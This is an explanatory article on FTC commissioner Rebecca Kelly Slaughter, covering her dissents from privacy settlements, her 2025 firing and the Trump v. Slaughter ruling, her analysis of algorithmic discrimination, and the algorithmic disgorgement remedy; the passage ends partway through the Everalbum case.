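# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on algorithmic harms and algorithmic disgorgement at the FTC

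## Slaughter's career at the Federal Trade Commission and her removal

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter is an American lawyer who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency of the United States, from May 2018 until President Donald Trump fired her in March 2025. She was its acting chair for part of 2021. People who work on technology policy know her mostly for a 2021 article on how algorithms harm people and for championing algorithmic disgorgement, an order that makes a company delete unlawfully obtained data and the models it built with that data. Lawyers are more likely to know her as the losing party in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets presidents fire FTC commissioners at will.

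### What the FTC can do

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Five commissioners run it. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them to staggered seven-year terms, with no more than three from any one party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Three commissioners can still outvote the other two, but the party limit gives the minority a vote on every case and a place to publish dissents. Slaughter spent her first years at the agency in the minority.

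The FTC enforces about 80 statutes. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts grouped its powers into three categories: writing rules with the force of law, investigating businesses and deciding charges against them in in-house proceedings, and suing in federal court, where it can ask for injunctions, civil penalties or refunds. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a market study, known as a Section 6(b) study, without accusing them of a violation. Its industry-wide rules against unfair or deceptive practices, known as Section 18 rules, must go through a slower procedure than most federal rules.

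Many FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated duties, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. These settlements matter more in privacy than in other areas because the United States has no general federal privacy statute, and companies look to past orders to learn what the agency will tolerate. In *FTC Data Privacy Enforcement*, a speech at New York University's law school, Slaughter (2020) called the result "essentially a common law" of data privacy. On that view, a weak settlement with one company also sets a weak precedent for others.

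Most of this enforcement rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deception and unfairness. Deception is a misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers. A company that promises not to share its users' data and then shares it has deceived them, and the FTC can prove that by setting the promise beside the conduct. Unfairness needs no broken promise, but the agency has to show three things:

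- the conduct causes substantial injury;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC had relied mostly on deception in privacy cases because it is easier to prove. Slaughter wanted it to plead unfairness as well wherever the facts allowed. Other companies learn from a deception count only that they must keep their promises, and they can comply by promising very little. Adding an unfairness count shows them that careless or unexpected uses of data are illegal even where nobody lied. She accepted that courts might disagree, for instance by finding that a high risk of exposure is not a substantial injury, but argued that such losses would at least strengthen the case for a federal privacy law.

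### From Senate counsel to acting chair

Slaughter trained at Yale Law School, practiced briefly at the law firm Sidley Austin, and then worked for years as a counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer of New York. She joined the FTC on May 2, 2018, in a Democratic seat, during Trump's first term and under a Republican majority. President Joe Biden made her acting chair on January 21, 2021, and she held the post until June 15. During that time, the Supreme Court eliminated the agency's main route to monetary relief, and the agency finalized an order requiring the photo app Everalbum to delete its models. Lina Khan then became chair, and Slaughter joined her majority. In December 2022 she voted for the case against Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, which ended in a judgment of hundreds of millions of dollars under the federal children's privacy law. Biden later renominated her (Smith,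 *Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026), and the Senate confirmed her in 2024.

The ideas she brought to the chair came from her time in the minority, especially from two settlements in the summer of 2019. The Republican majority presented the terms of both as historic, but she and the other Democrat, Rohit Chopra, voted against them.

### The Facebook settlement

Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012, after charges that it misled users about privacy. News broke in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had exploited Facebook users' data, and the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order. On July 24, 2019, the commissioners approved a settlement with a $5 billion penalty. The vote was 3–2 along party lines, according to TechFreedom's *Facebook Just Bought a $5 Billion Moat Around Its Business Model*.

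The Department of Justice, which filed the case in court, said the previous record for a civil penalty won on the FTC's behalf was $168 million, or 3.4 percent of this penalty. To calculate a range for the penalty, the FTC had counted each of roughly 900 million views of Facebook pages with allegedly deceptive privacy statements as one violation.

The rest of the order dealt with how Facebook made decisions. *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019) described its provisions as speed bumps for a chief executive who liked to move fast. Facebook had to document privacy risks and send the record to Mark Zuckerberg and the board. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy program complied, under threat of civil and even criminal penalties. An independent assessor would monitor the company and could alert the board and the FTC.

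In a passage that Workplace Fairness' *FTC strikes $5B Facebook settlement against fierce Democratic objections* reproduces, Slaughter wrote that the Commission should have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, where a public fight for the right outcome would be more likely to change the company. She objected that the settlement put no restriction on how Facebook collected or used people's data, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. The magazine added that Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked. The rise is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the violations were profitable, since a share price can rise simply because an investigation is ending.

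Chopra (2019) went further into the economics in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. He argued that the violations followed directly from a business model that makes money from watching users, so an order that left the model alone did not address their cause. He objected to the immunity that he said the deal gave Zuckerberg and other executives. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, he compared the paperwork to regulators telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves. He also wrote that if a company can break the law, pay a big penalty and still make a profit, "enforcement agencies cannot claim victory" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019).

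Joseph Simons, the Republican chairman, called the penalty "all the more remarkable given the FTC's limited authority," as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019). Wilson shared many of the worries about how companies collect and monetize data. But she said that the relief in an enforcement action has to relate to the violations alleged, and that a case about one company's breach of one order was the wrong place to set standards for a whole industry. She argued that Congress should decide what data companies may collect, noting that courts and Congress had punished the FTC for overreach in the 1970s.

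That is a serious reply to Slaughter's demand for limits on data, but a weaker one to her demand that the FTC sue Facebook and its chief executive, because suing them for violating an existing order would not have required the FTC to make new policy.

### The YouTube settlement

The same argument arose six weeks later in a case with far more detail about incentives. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Under the FTC's rule, personal information includes a persistent identifier, a code that lets a company recognize the same user over time and across websites. Advertisers use these codes for behavioral advertising, which is based on the viewer's past activity, while contextual advertising is based only on the video on the screen.

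The FTC and the New York attorney general charged that YouTube and its parent, Google, had used identifiers to serve behavioral advertising on channels they knew were for children. Google had marketed YouTube to advertisers as the new "Saturday Morning Cartoons." The company settled for $170 million, of which New York got $34 million and the FTC got the rest. That sum was almost 30 times the largest previous COPPA penalty, according to *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019).

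Under the order, everyone who uploaded a video would also have to say whether it was directed to children. If they said yes, YouTube would not run behavioral advertising on it or track the viewer.

Slaughter (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, supported the complaint and praised much of this. She objected that nothing in the order made YouTube check whether uploaders were telling the truth, even though they could gain from lying. YouTube gave channel owners 55 percent of their advertising revenue and warned them that turning off behavioral advertising could significantly reduce their income. A toy company such as Mattel would probably label its videos honestly, since it makes its money from toys and is easy to sue. But many of the more than 23 million channels were small, opaque or outside the country, and their owners were sure to lose money by labeling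 honestly while facing almost no risk of an FTC case.

YouTube had the same incentive, because it also lost money whenever behavioral advertising was turned off. Slaughter thought the order left a gap in its restrictions on YouTube and might even protect the company from liability. A general-audience platform is liable under COPPA only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from users of a child-directed channel, and YouTube could now cite an uploader's false label as evidence that it had not known.

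Slaughter wanted a "technological backstop", software that would find child-directed videos that uploaders had not labeled and turn off behavioral advertising on them. She considered this well within YouTube's ability because it already sorted videos by age group, including a "Y" rating for ages 0 to 7. She conceded that COPPA does not require such a system. COPPA does not require uploaders to label their videos either, but the majority had included labeling in the order. Courts let the FTC impose duties beyond the statute, called fencing-in relief, if the duties are reasonably related to the violations.

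Simons and Wilson called the backstop an "empty gesture." They argued that Google could meet the letter of the order with a half-hearted system that gave parents a false sense of security, and that the software would also restrict videos that were not for children until someone corrected the mistake. If a false label could shield YouTube, they reasoned, a bad classifier could too, but they thought neither would because the FTC could always bring a new case on new evidence. They agreed that some creators had no incentive to label honestly, and promised to sweep YouTube channels for violations. They also noted that the FTC had already brought COPPA cases against foreign companies, and that sending YouTube a copy of a warning letter to a foreign channel could help establish the platform's knowledge.

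Several of these points concern how the provision was drafted. The risk of a classifier built half-heartedly is a reason to write a stricter clause, and Slaughter said the result would depend on how well the provision was written and how willingly YouTube carried it out. The promised sweep also doesn't fully address her arithmetic, because the company keeps the revenue while an agency with far fewer staff has to do the checking.

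The majority's better argument was that a settlement would protect children immediately, while litigation would take years and might win less. Slaughter pointed out that the FTC had never taken a COPPA case to trial, so neither side knew what a judge would order.

Chopra's separate *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) on YouTube focused on the money. He wrote that this was the third time since 2011 that the FTC had sanctioned Google over privacy, and that illegally harvesting children's data had been extremely lucrative. Slaughter largely agreed, adding that a penalty should follow from the statutory factors and the facts of the case, and that comparing it with past awards proved nothing. Simons and Wilson answered that the penalty did exceed Google's illegal gains, properly defined. They argued that only revenue from channels that Google provably knew about should count,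 because in court the FTC would have to prove actual knowledge channel by channel.

### Making violations unprofitable

Slaughter generalized these objections in an October 2020 speech. She said that every FTC order should both keep the defendant from repeating the conduct (specific deterrence) and persuade everyone else in the market that it is not worth the risk (general deterrence).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a violation brings in $100 million and companies think they have a one-in-four chance of getting caught. A $100 million penalty would still leave an expected profit of $75 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. A record fine can fall well short of that, which is why record fines did not much reassure either dissenter.

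To set a remedy this way, the agency has to know what the violator gained. The FTC's economists routinely estimated the harm to consumers. Slaughter proposed that they also estimate everything the company gained, including revenue, growth, goodwill and competitive advantage, and then work out what remedy would make the violation unprofitable. This would have given the commissioners a figure to debate in a case like YouTube, though they could still have disagreed about it because goodwill and competitive advantage are hard to value.

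Slaughter also wanted investigators to ask in every case what senior executives had known and done, and to name them as defendants where the law allowed. The law allows this only if the executives took part in the illegal practice or had authority to control it. She wanted companies to publish their privacy assessments. The FTC had no power to seek civil penalties for most first-time privacy violations, and refunds make little sense when a service is free. For those cases she listed other remedies, including "disgorgement of data," which may let the agency take the data that produces a company's profits when it cannot take the profits themselves.

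Slaughter acknowledged that tougher terms would mean fewer settlements and more litigation, and therefore fewer cases. She thought fewer cases could still protect consumers better if each one deterred more, though she did not estimate how much more deterrence would be needed to make up for the lost cases.

### The removal

Trump named a new chair when his second term began in January 2025, and Khan resigned a few weeks later. That left two Republicans and two Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Trump fired both Democrats on March 18. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and the dismissal letter alleged none of these. It described their continued service as inconsistent with the administration's priorities and cited the president's authority under Article II of the Constitution.

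Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, which ended his claims. Slaughter's case rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision about the same agency and the same removal clause. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a commissioner appointed by Herbert Hoover, without giving a cause. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and therefore not part of the president's executive power.

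The lower courts followed that precedent. On July 17, 2025, a federal district judge declared the firing unlawful and barred the government from interfering with Slaughter's duties. An appeals court paused the ruling within days, then let it take effect on September 2 in a 2–1 vote, finding that the government had no prospect of success while *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) stood. Slaughter returned to office, but the Supreme Court put the ruling on hold on September 8. In its September 22 order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), from which Justice Elena Kagan dissented, the Court kept her out of office and agreed to hear the case itself. The parties were to argue whether the FTC's removal protections violated the separation of powers and, if so, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

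The Court heard argument in December and ruled 6–3 for Trump on June 29, 2026. Roberts reasoned that Article II vests "the executive Power" in one president, who needs subordinates to help him execute the laws and cannot answer for them unless he can fire them. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, whose 1789 debates over the first executive departments treated removal as the president's right, and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision about a postmaster.

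Roberts considered the FTC an easy case because writing binding rules, deciding charges in house and suing in federal court are all executive acts. The 1935 Court had held otherwise only by taking what he called an "almost fictional" view of the agency, which later decisions had abandoned. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," he wrote. Slaughter had argued that Congress built dozens of agencies in reliance on the precedent. Roberts replied that Congress could not acquire a power through long use if the Constitution gives that power to someone else.

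Slaughter accepted at argument that the president has removal power by default, but maintained that Congress may reasonably limit it. She did not defend the old reasoning on its own terms or claim that today's FTC exercises no executive power. Roberts answered that her reasonableness test would let Congress put most of the executive branch, even much of the Justice Department, beyond the president's control.

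Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out her argument. She argued that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials, that the Convention did not debate the subject, and that early writers disagreed about it more than the majority acknowledged. Congress had been creating independent agencies since the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, and she thought such a mixed record should have made the Court slow to upset more than a century of practice. She also argued that in 1789 the House decided that the president could remove officers without Congress's permission, but not whether Congress could set limits on removal. Roberts quoted this distinction and rejected it, treating the two questions as the same. They are not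 obviously the same, and much of the historical dispute depends on whether they are.

Sotomayor also challenged the majority's exceptions, asking why agencies that influence monetary policy should alone escape a constitutional rule. The majority said its decision did not apply to the Federal Reserve, because of a distinct tradition going back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*. Sotomayor's question is awkward for the majority because the Federal Reserve also writes binding rules for private banks.

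The decision left the FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party, the National Law Review noted. The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways Congress could still restrain the agency, including requiring a supermajority for a commission to act. Because the president's party normally holds a bare majority of the seats, it would then need the consent of a minority-party member. Any such law would probably need enough votes to override a veto. Slaughter moved to New York University in September 2026.

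## How algorithms cause harm, and which laws reach it

In August 2021, two months after Khan replaced her as chair, Slaughter published her fullest account of how algorithms hurt people, written with two of her staff, Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) describes six mechanisms of harm and reviews the FTC's legal powers for ones that could address them. Three of the mechanisms are flaws in an algorithm's design: faulty inputs, faulty conclusions and failure to test. The others are proxy discrimination, surveillance capitalism and threats to competition, which can arise even when an algorithm works as its designers intended. Slaughter and her coauthors acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that one algorithm can fall under several headings.

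### Flaws in design

An algorithm that learns from past data tends to reproduce the patterns in it, including the unfair ones. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma program for high school students, canceled its exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict the scores. The inputs included teachers' estimated grades and the past results of each student's school. A strong student at a school with weak past results could therefore get a lower score than she would have earned on the exams, and some students reportedly lost scholarships or college places. The term "faulty inputs" is slightly misleading here, because the schools' past results may have been accurate but were a bad guide to how an individual student would do.

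Software can cause harm by drawing faulty conclusions. One company claimed it could profile more than sixty of a job applicant's personality traits, from "resourceful" to "cultured," using a 30-second video. A review of more than a thousand studies had found that facial movements alone are at best an incomplete guide to what someone feels. Applicants can miss out on jobs because of such a score, and Slaughter thought people with disabilities were at particular risk because they may present differently from a company's other applicants. Employers are also harmed if they pay for predictions that don't work.

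The article's best-documented example concerns failure to test an algorithm. Health care providers used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients with chronic illnesses who needed extra care. It gave each patient a risk score based on past health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores in a 2019 study of about 40,000 white and 6,000 Black patients at one hospital. They found that white patients spend more on care than equally sick Black patients.

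Suppose two patients have the same three chronic conditions, but one had $12,000 in bills last year and the other had $8,000. The algorithm gives the first patient a higher score. If the cutoff for extra care corresponds to $10,000 in bills, only the first patient gets it.

As a result, Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients flagged for extra care by more than half. The manufacturer then worked with them on a corrected version, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. The researchers also estimated that the health care industry applies similar tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

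Slaughter blamed a failure to test because the flaw could have been found. Anyone who thought about why people spend money on health care should have questioned the measure in advance, and comparing scores with patients' actual health could have exposed the problem years earlier. But a company can run that comparison only if it knows which group each person belongs to. LinkedIn's search engine used to suggest men's names to people who typed common women's names, such as "Stephan Williams" for "Stephanie Williams." The company first denied any bias, but one of its executives later conceded it and explained that LinkedIn had left gender out of its data, so it could not check whether the results were fair to women.

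### Harms from algorithms that work as intended

Proxy discrimination means using a neutral-looking variable that stands in for a protected trait such as race or sex. Slaughter's most striking evidence comes from a 2019 study of Facebook advertising by Muhammad Ali and colleagues. They placed adverts for three jobs and asked for an identical audience each time. Facebook's software, which tries to show adverts to the people likeliest to click, delivered them very differently:

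| Job advertised | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry worker | 72% white, 90% male |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

People who never see an advert can't apply, and they don't know what they missed. The study gives stronger evidence of the outcome than of the mechanism, since it does not identify which variables served as proxies. That would not have mattered much to Slaughter, who wanted companies to be liable for proxy discrimination with a disparate impact even when nobody intended it, partly because a company that does intend it can use an opaque algorithm to hide its intent.

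"Surveillance capitalism" is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model that collects data about people in order to capture their attention and sell it. The software uses records of what people watch and click to keep them watching, largely regardless of the content. Slaughter was most worried about children. She cited a study which found that toddlers who start from harmless YouTube videos and browse at random are likely to encounter disturbing ones, some of them showing familiar cartoon characters in violent or lewd scenes. YouTube had removed only about a fifth of the disturbing videos the researchers identified. Surveillance capitalism is the loosest of the six categories. Slaughter and colleagues also included misinformation, radicalization and damage to mental health in it, and no single law covers all of these harms.

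On competition, Slaughter's example of personalized pricing is ZipRecruiter, a job-matching company. In 2015 it replaced a flat $99 subscription with fees that varied by customer, based on answers to a survey. Profits rose 84 percent compared with the $99 price. This is rather weak evidence of harm, because most customers ended up paying less. Her concern was that the practice could lead to sellers charging each customer the most they would pay. A customer who would pay $150 and is charged $99 gains $51, and a seller that could estimate everyone's limit precisely would keep all such gains. She also worried that pricing software could help companies collude without an agreement, citing a study of German towns with two competing gas stations, where prices rose after both stations adopted it.

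### The laws she matched to the harms

Slaughter thought civil rights law was the natural place to start, since it already bans discrimination in employment, housing, credit and health care and makes no exception for software. But the FTC does not enforce most of those laws, so she looked at what it does enforce:

- Deception covers vendors who claim without adequate evidence that their software can, say, predict which job candidates will succeed.
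- Unfairness could cover secretly collecting sensitive data to feed an algorithm, and excluding people from an opportunity because of a protected trait.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other traits. She argued that it can cover a lender that uses proxies to decide whom to target with high-interest loans.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell reports on consumers, such as tenant screeners, to take reasonable steps to make them as accurate as possible. It also requires notices to people who are turned down because of a report.
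- COPPA, the children's privacy law behind the YouTube settlement she had opposed, limits the collection of children's data.

These laws apply most clearly to deceptive claims about algorithms, because the FTC has always demanded evidence for advertising claims. They apply much less clearly to a failure to test. None of them plainly required the maker of the health care algorithm to check its results by race, and Slaughter looked mainly to new rules or legislation for a general duty to audit. She also saw a gap in the notices sent to rejected applicants, which tell an applicant about her own case but not whether the lender is systematically turning down people like her.

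Slaughter wanted any new regime to rest on three principles: transparency, fairness and accountability. Transparency means that companies make automated decisions as explainable as possible, though she warned that endless pop-up notices would achieve nothing. Fairness, which she admitted is sometimes hard to define, means limits or bans on discriminatory uses. Accountability means that companies audit their own systems and offer redress for mistakes. She added that some uses, which she did not name, may threaten such profound injustice that a moratorium would be appropriate.

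### Asking lenders to test themselves

Her most practical proposal concerned Regulation B, which implements ECOA and generally forbids lenders to ask about race, sex and other protected traits. The rule was meant to prevent discrimination by keeping lenders from knowing these traits, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. Mortgages are the exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect the data. So regulators can look for racial gaps in mortgage lending, while for car loans or credit cards they usually have to guess borrowers' race from surnames and addresses.

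Regulation B had an exception that let lenders collect the data to test their own compliance, but very few used it. Slaughter and colleagues suspected that lenders feared creating evidence against themselves. To change that incentive, she proposed that enforcers treat testing followed by corrections as a strong sign of good faith, and a failure to test as indifference. Lenders would have to show that they were not also using the data for marketing or other forbidden purposes.

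This would address the blindness LinkedIn ran into, but it would only partly remove the fear, because private plaintiffs could still sue a company that the FTC had credited for good faith. The proposal also assumes that lenders have a reason to worry about unintended disparities, and the federal government has been removing that reason since 2025.

### Discrimination as an unfair practice

Slaughter's most disputed claim was that the FTC can treat discrimination as an unfair practice. Chopra had argued this before her, in an October 2020 speech that the Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak (2024) later quoted. He pointed out that laws like ECOA leave many areas of the economy uncovered. The ban on unfair practices doesn't have the same gaps because it applies to most businesses.

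Slaughter conceded that the FTC's unfairness authority was "an imperfect tool." The agency must prove that victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury and that benefits to consumers do not outweigh it, neither of which a plaintiff has to prove in an ordinary civil rights case. The second requirement could be hard to meet in cases about algorithms. She cited a study of mortgage lending in which face-to-face lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 7.9 hundredths of a percentage point more in interest on home purchases, compared with 5.3 for lenders using algorithms. On a $300,000 loan, that is roughly an extra $237 a year compared with $159. The algorithmic lenders still discriminated, but they could argue that their software left minority borrowers better off than face-to-face lending would have.

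The FTC used cases against car dealers to develop the theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice. In April 2022, it and Illinois reached a $10 million settlement with Napleton Automotive Group over unwanted add-ons and higher charges to Black customers. The discrimination count relied on ECOA, but Slaughter and Khan wrote separately that the conduct was also unfair. That October, in a case that Passport Automotive Group settled for more than $3 million, the agency alleged discrimination both as an unfair practice and as a violation of ECOA.

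The FTC did so again on August 15, 2024, against Coulter Motor Company of Arizona. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, said the company was charged with imposing higher costs on Latino customers than on similarly situated white ones. According to JD Supra, they argued that the FTC can bring disparate-impact claims under both Section 5 and ECOA. Under disparate impact, a company can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the company's intent.

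In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) accepted the ECOA claim with some reservation and dissented from the unfairness claim. A day later the FTC charged another dealer, Asbury Automotive Group, which had allegedly made Black customers pay nearly $300 more than white ones for the same add-ons, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2024). Ferguson, a Republican, became chairman in January 2025.

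The FTC has since abandoned disparate impact in a policy statement and begun reviewing three earlier settlements with dealer groups, according to Auto Remarketing's *FTC reviews 3 dealer group settlements after abandoning disparate impact*. The agency now says that it never had statutory authority to bring such claims and that they would require it to analyze outcomes by race, which it considers contrary to constitutional values. It also objects that the theory has no limits, since "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently."

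The last objection is overstated, because the three-part unfairness test already limits what the FTC can challenge. But the test does not specify which groups are protected or how large a disparity between groups has to be, while Congress specified at least the protected groups in each civil rights statute. The closest court ruling also went against Slaughter's view. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas held in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* that a nearly identical unfairness power did not let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) police discrimination, because Congress had not clearly granted such broad authority. Napleton, Passport and Coulter all settled, so none produced a ruling on the FTC's own power.

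### Disparate impact in credit law since 2025

ECOA looked like a much stronger legal basis when Slaughter wrote. Regulation B had recognized an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could.

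The CFPB, which writes Regulation B, proposed the change that November (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). It received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). The bureau finalized the rule nearly unchanged on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not create disparate-impact liability.

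The FTC had meanwhile asked the Justice Department what the statute means. The department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concluded that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. It relies on a 2015 Supreme Court test, under which a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's mindset. The Fair Housing Act met that test because it forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for a prohibited reason. ECOA forbids a creditor to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait, and has no similar phrase about results.

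Supporters of the old reading, including Slaughter in the Coulter statement, relied on ECOA's history. Committee reports from 1976 endorsed looking at the effects of a creditor's practices and cited the employment case that had established disparate impact. The Justice Department replied that committee reports are not law and that the 1976 amendments did not change the key words. The 2015 decision was harder for the department to explain, because it also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act that lacks the phrase about availability. The department says the second section takes its meaning from the section next to it, which is plausible, but the Court did not say so explicitly. The same office had advised in 2018 that the old reading of ECOA was reasonable, but courts at that time deferred to agencies' reasonable readings and no longer do.

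Two nonprofit groups and two companies that help lenders look for bias sued the CFPB over its revised ECOA rule on May 27, 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) and its later coverage. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. One plaintiff, SolasAI, alleges that clients have already paused work with it, National Mortgage Professional's *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB’s ECOA Overhaul* reports. Such pauses would be expected if lenders had been testing for bias mainly to avoid liability.

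A lender that picks a neutral variable because it tracks race is still breaking the law, as the Justice Department pointed out. But the federal government now reads ECOA as not covering an algorithm that finds such a variable without anyone intending it. Mortgage borrowers still have some protection because the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Private litigation also continues. In February 2026, an appeals court revived a class action over Navy Federal Credit Union's mortgage lending, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026).

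### Whether opacity makes discrimination harder to prove

Slaughter wrote that discrimination is already hard to demonstrate and that the opacity of algorithms makes it even harder. Many legal scholars agree. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue the opposite, at least for disparate impact.

They compare algorithms with human decision-makers, whose minds also can't be inspected. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women at the retailer could not sue as one class over pay and promotion, because thousands of managers had each used their own judgment and there was no single practice to challenge, as there is with an algorithm. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued after employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him more than 100 times. A federal judge called the system a "unified policy" and let a nationwide case go forward.

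Plaintiffs don't need to understand the model, either. They can run it on a set of applicants and compare the results by race. The company then has to justify using the model, which is difficult if its own engineers can't explain it. Plaintiffs can also propose an alternative, such as dropping one variable, and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a manager's intuition.

Few cases have succeeded, and Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler want regulators to have a right to see aggregate results, companies to report outcomes by group, and testers to be able to submit fictitious applications, as they have long done in housing.

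Slaughter's examples mostly support Kim and Eisler. Obermeyer's team found the health care bias by comparing scores with patients' health, and Ali's team found the advertising skew by buying adverts, so neither needed access to the software's internal workings. Her complaint about rejection notices also matches their point that applicants see only their own result. They disagree about whether the law needs to change, and here Kim and Eisler are too optimistic. They treat an algorithm as a fixed process that anyone with access can rerun, but companies retrain their models and advertising systems respond to what users click, so a later test may not describe the system that rejected an applicant.

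They also rely on a doctrine that the federal government has stopped enforcing. They note that a later administration could reverse the Justice Department's position, but a Supreme Court ruling on ECOA would be much harder to undo. They concede that even where the doctrine survives, correcting a biased algorithm may require a redesign that takes race into account, which the Court increasingly treats as discrimination.

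## Deleting models built on unlawfully obtained data

Once the FTC shows that a company broke the law, it must decide what the company should lose. Singer and Goodyear (2021) pointed out in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* that in earlier privacy cases the agency had sometimes made companies delete data but let them keep the algorithms trained on it. That could leave a company with most of the benefit, because it can sell a trained face recognition model without looking at the photos again.

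Slaughter argued that a company that unlawfully takes data should give up both the data and the algorithms it built from the data, just as the FTC routinely takes back money that companies make by marketing products deceptively. She said this in a speech on February 10, 2021, three weeks after becoming acting chair, which Columbia Law School published as *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*. In their article that August, Slaughter and colleagues called this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. They told companies that it was "not worth it" to collect data illegally to train AI.

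### Where the remedy came from

Slaughter promoted the remedy but did not invent it. The FTC first used it in 2019 in the cases over Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm in the Facebook scandal. Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that the firm and its partners paid people a few dollars each to take a survey and share their Facebook data. Half refused at first, so the survey added a promise not to download names or other identifying information. The survey app collected their Facebook IDs anyway. It gathered data on as many as 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher working with the firm, trained an algorithm to predict people's personalities from the pages they liked, and the firm used the results to profile voters.

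On July 24, 2019, the day it announced the Facebook settlement, the FTC accepted settlements with Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive that required both men to destroy algorithms derived from the data. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the commissioners ruled against it that November on the undisputed facts. The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations," that came even partly from it.

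The next case was against Everalbum, a photo app company. The commissioners approved the settlement 5–0 in January 2021 under Simons, the Republican chairman who had defended the Facebook and YouTube settlements. Chopra wrote the separate statement, which the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) reprints. He called the order "an important course correction," because the Facebook and YouTube settlements had let those companies keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data.

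Slaughter turned these orders into a general principle and said, as head of the agency, that she wanted to apply it in other cases. Lawyers for technology companies noticed, and Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes one who expected the FTC to consider issuing formal demands for information on the subject over the following months and years.

### The Everalbum order

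Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them and turned it on for everyone. From May 2018, users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union could choose whether to use it, but everyone else had no way to turn it off until April 2019, according to the FTC. But from July 2018, a help article told users that face recognition was off unless they activated it. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept all of them until at least October 2019.

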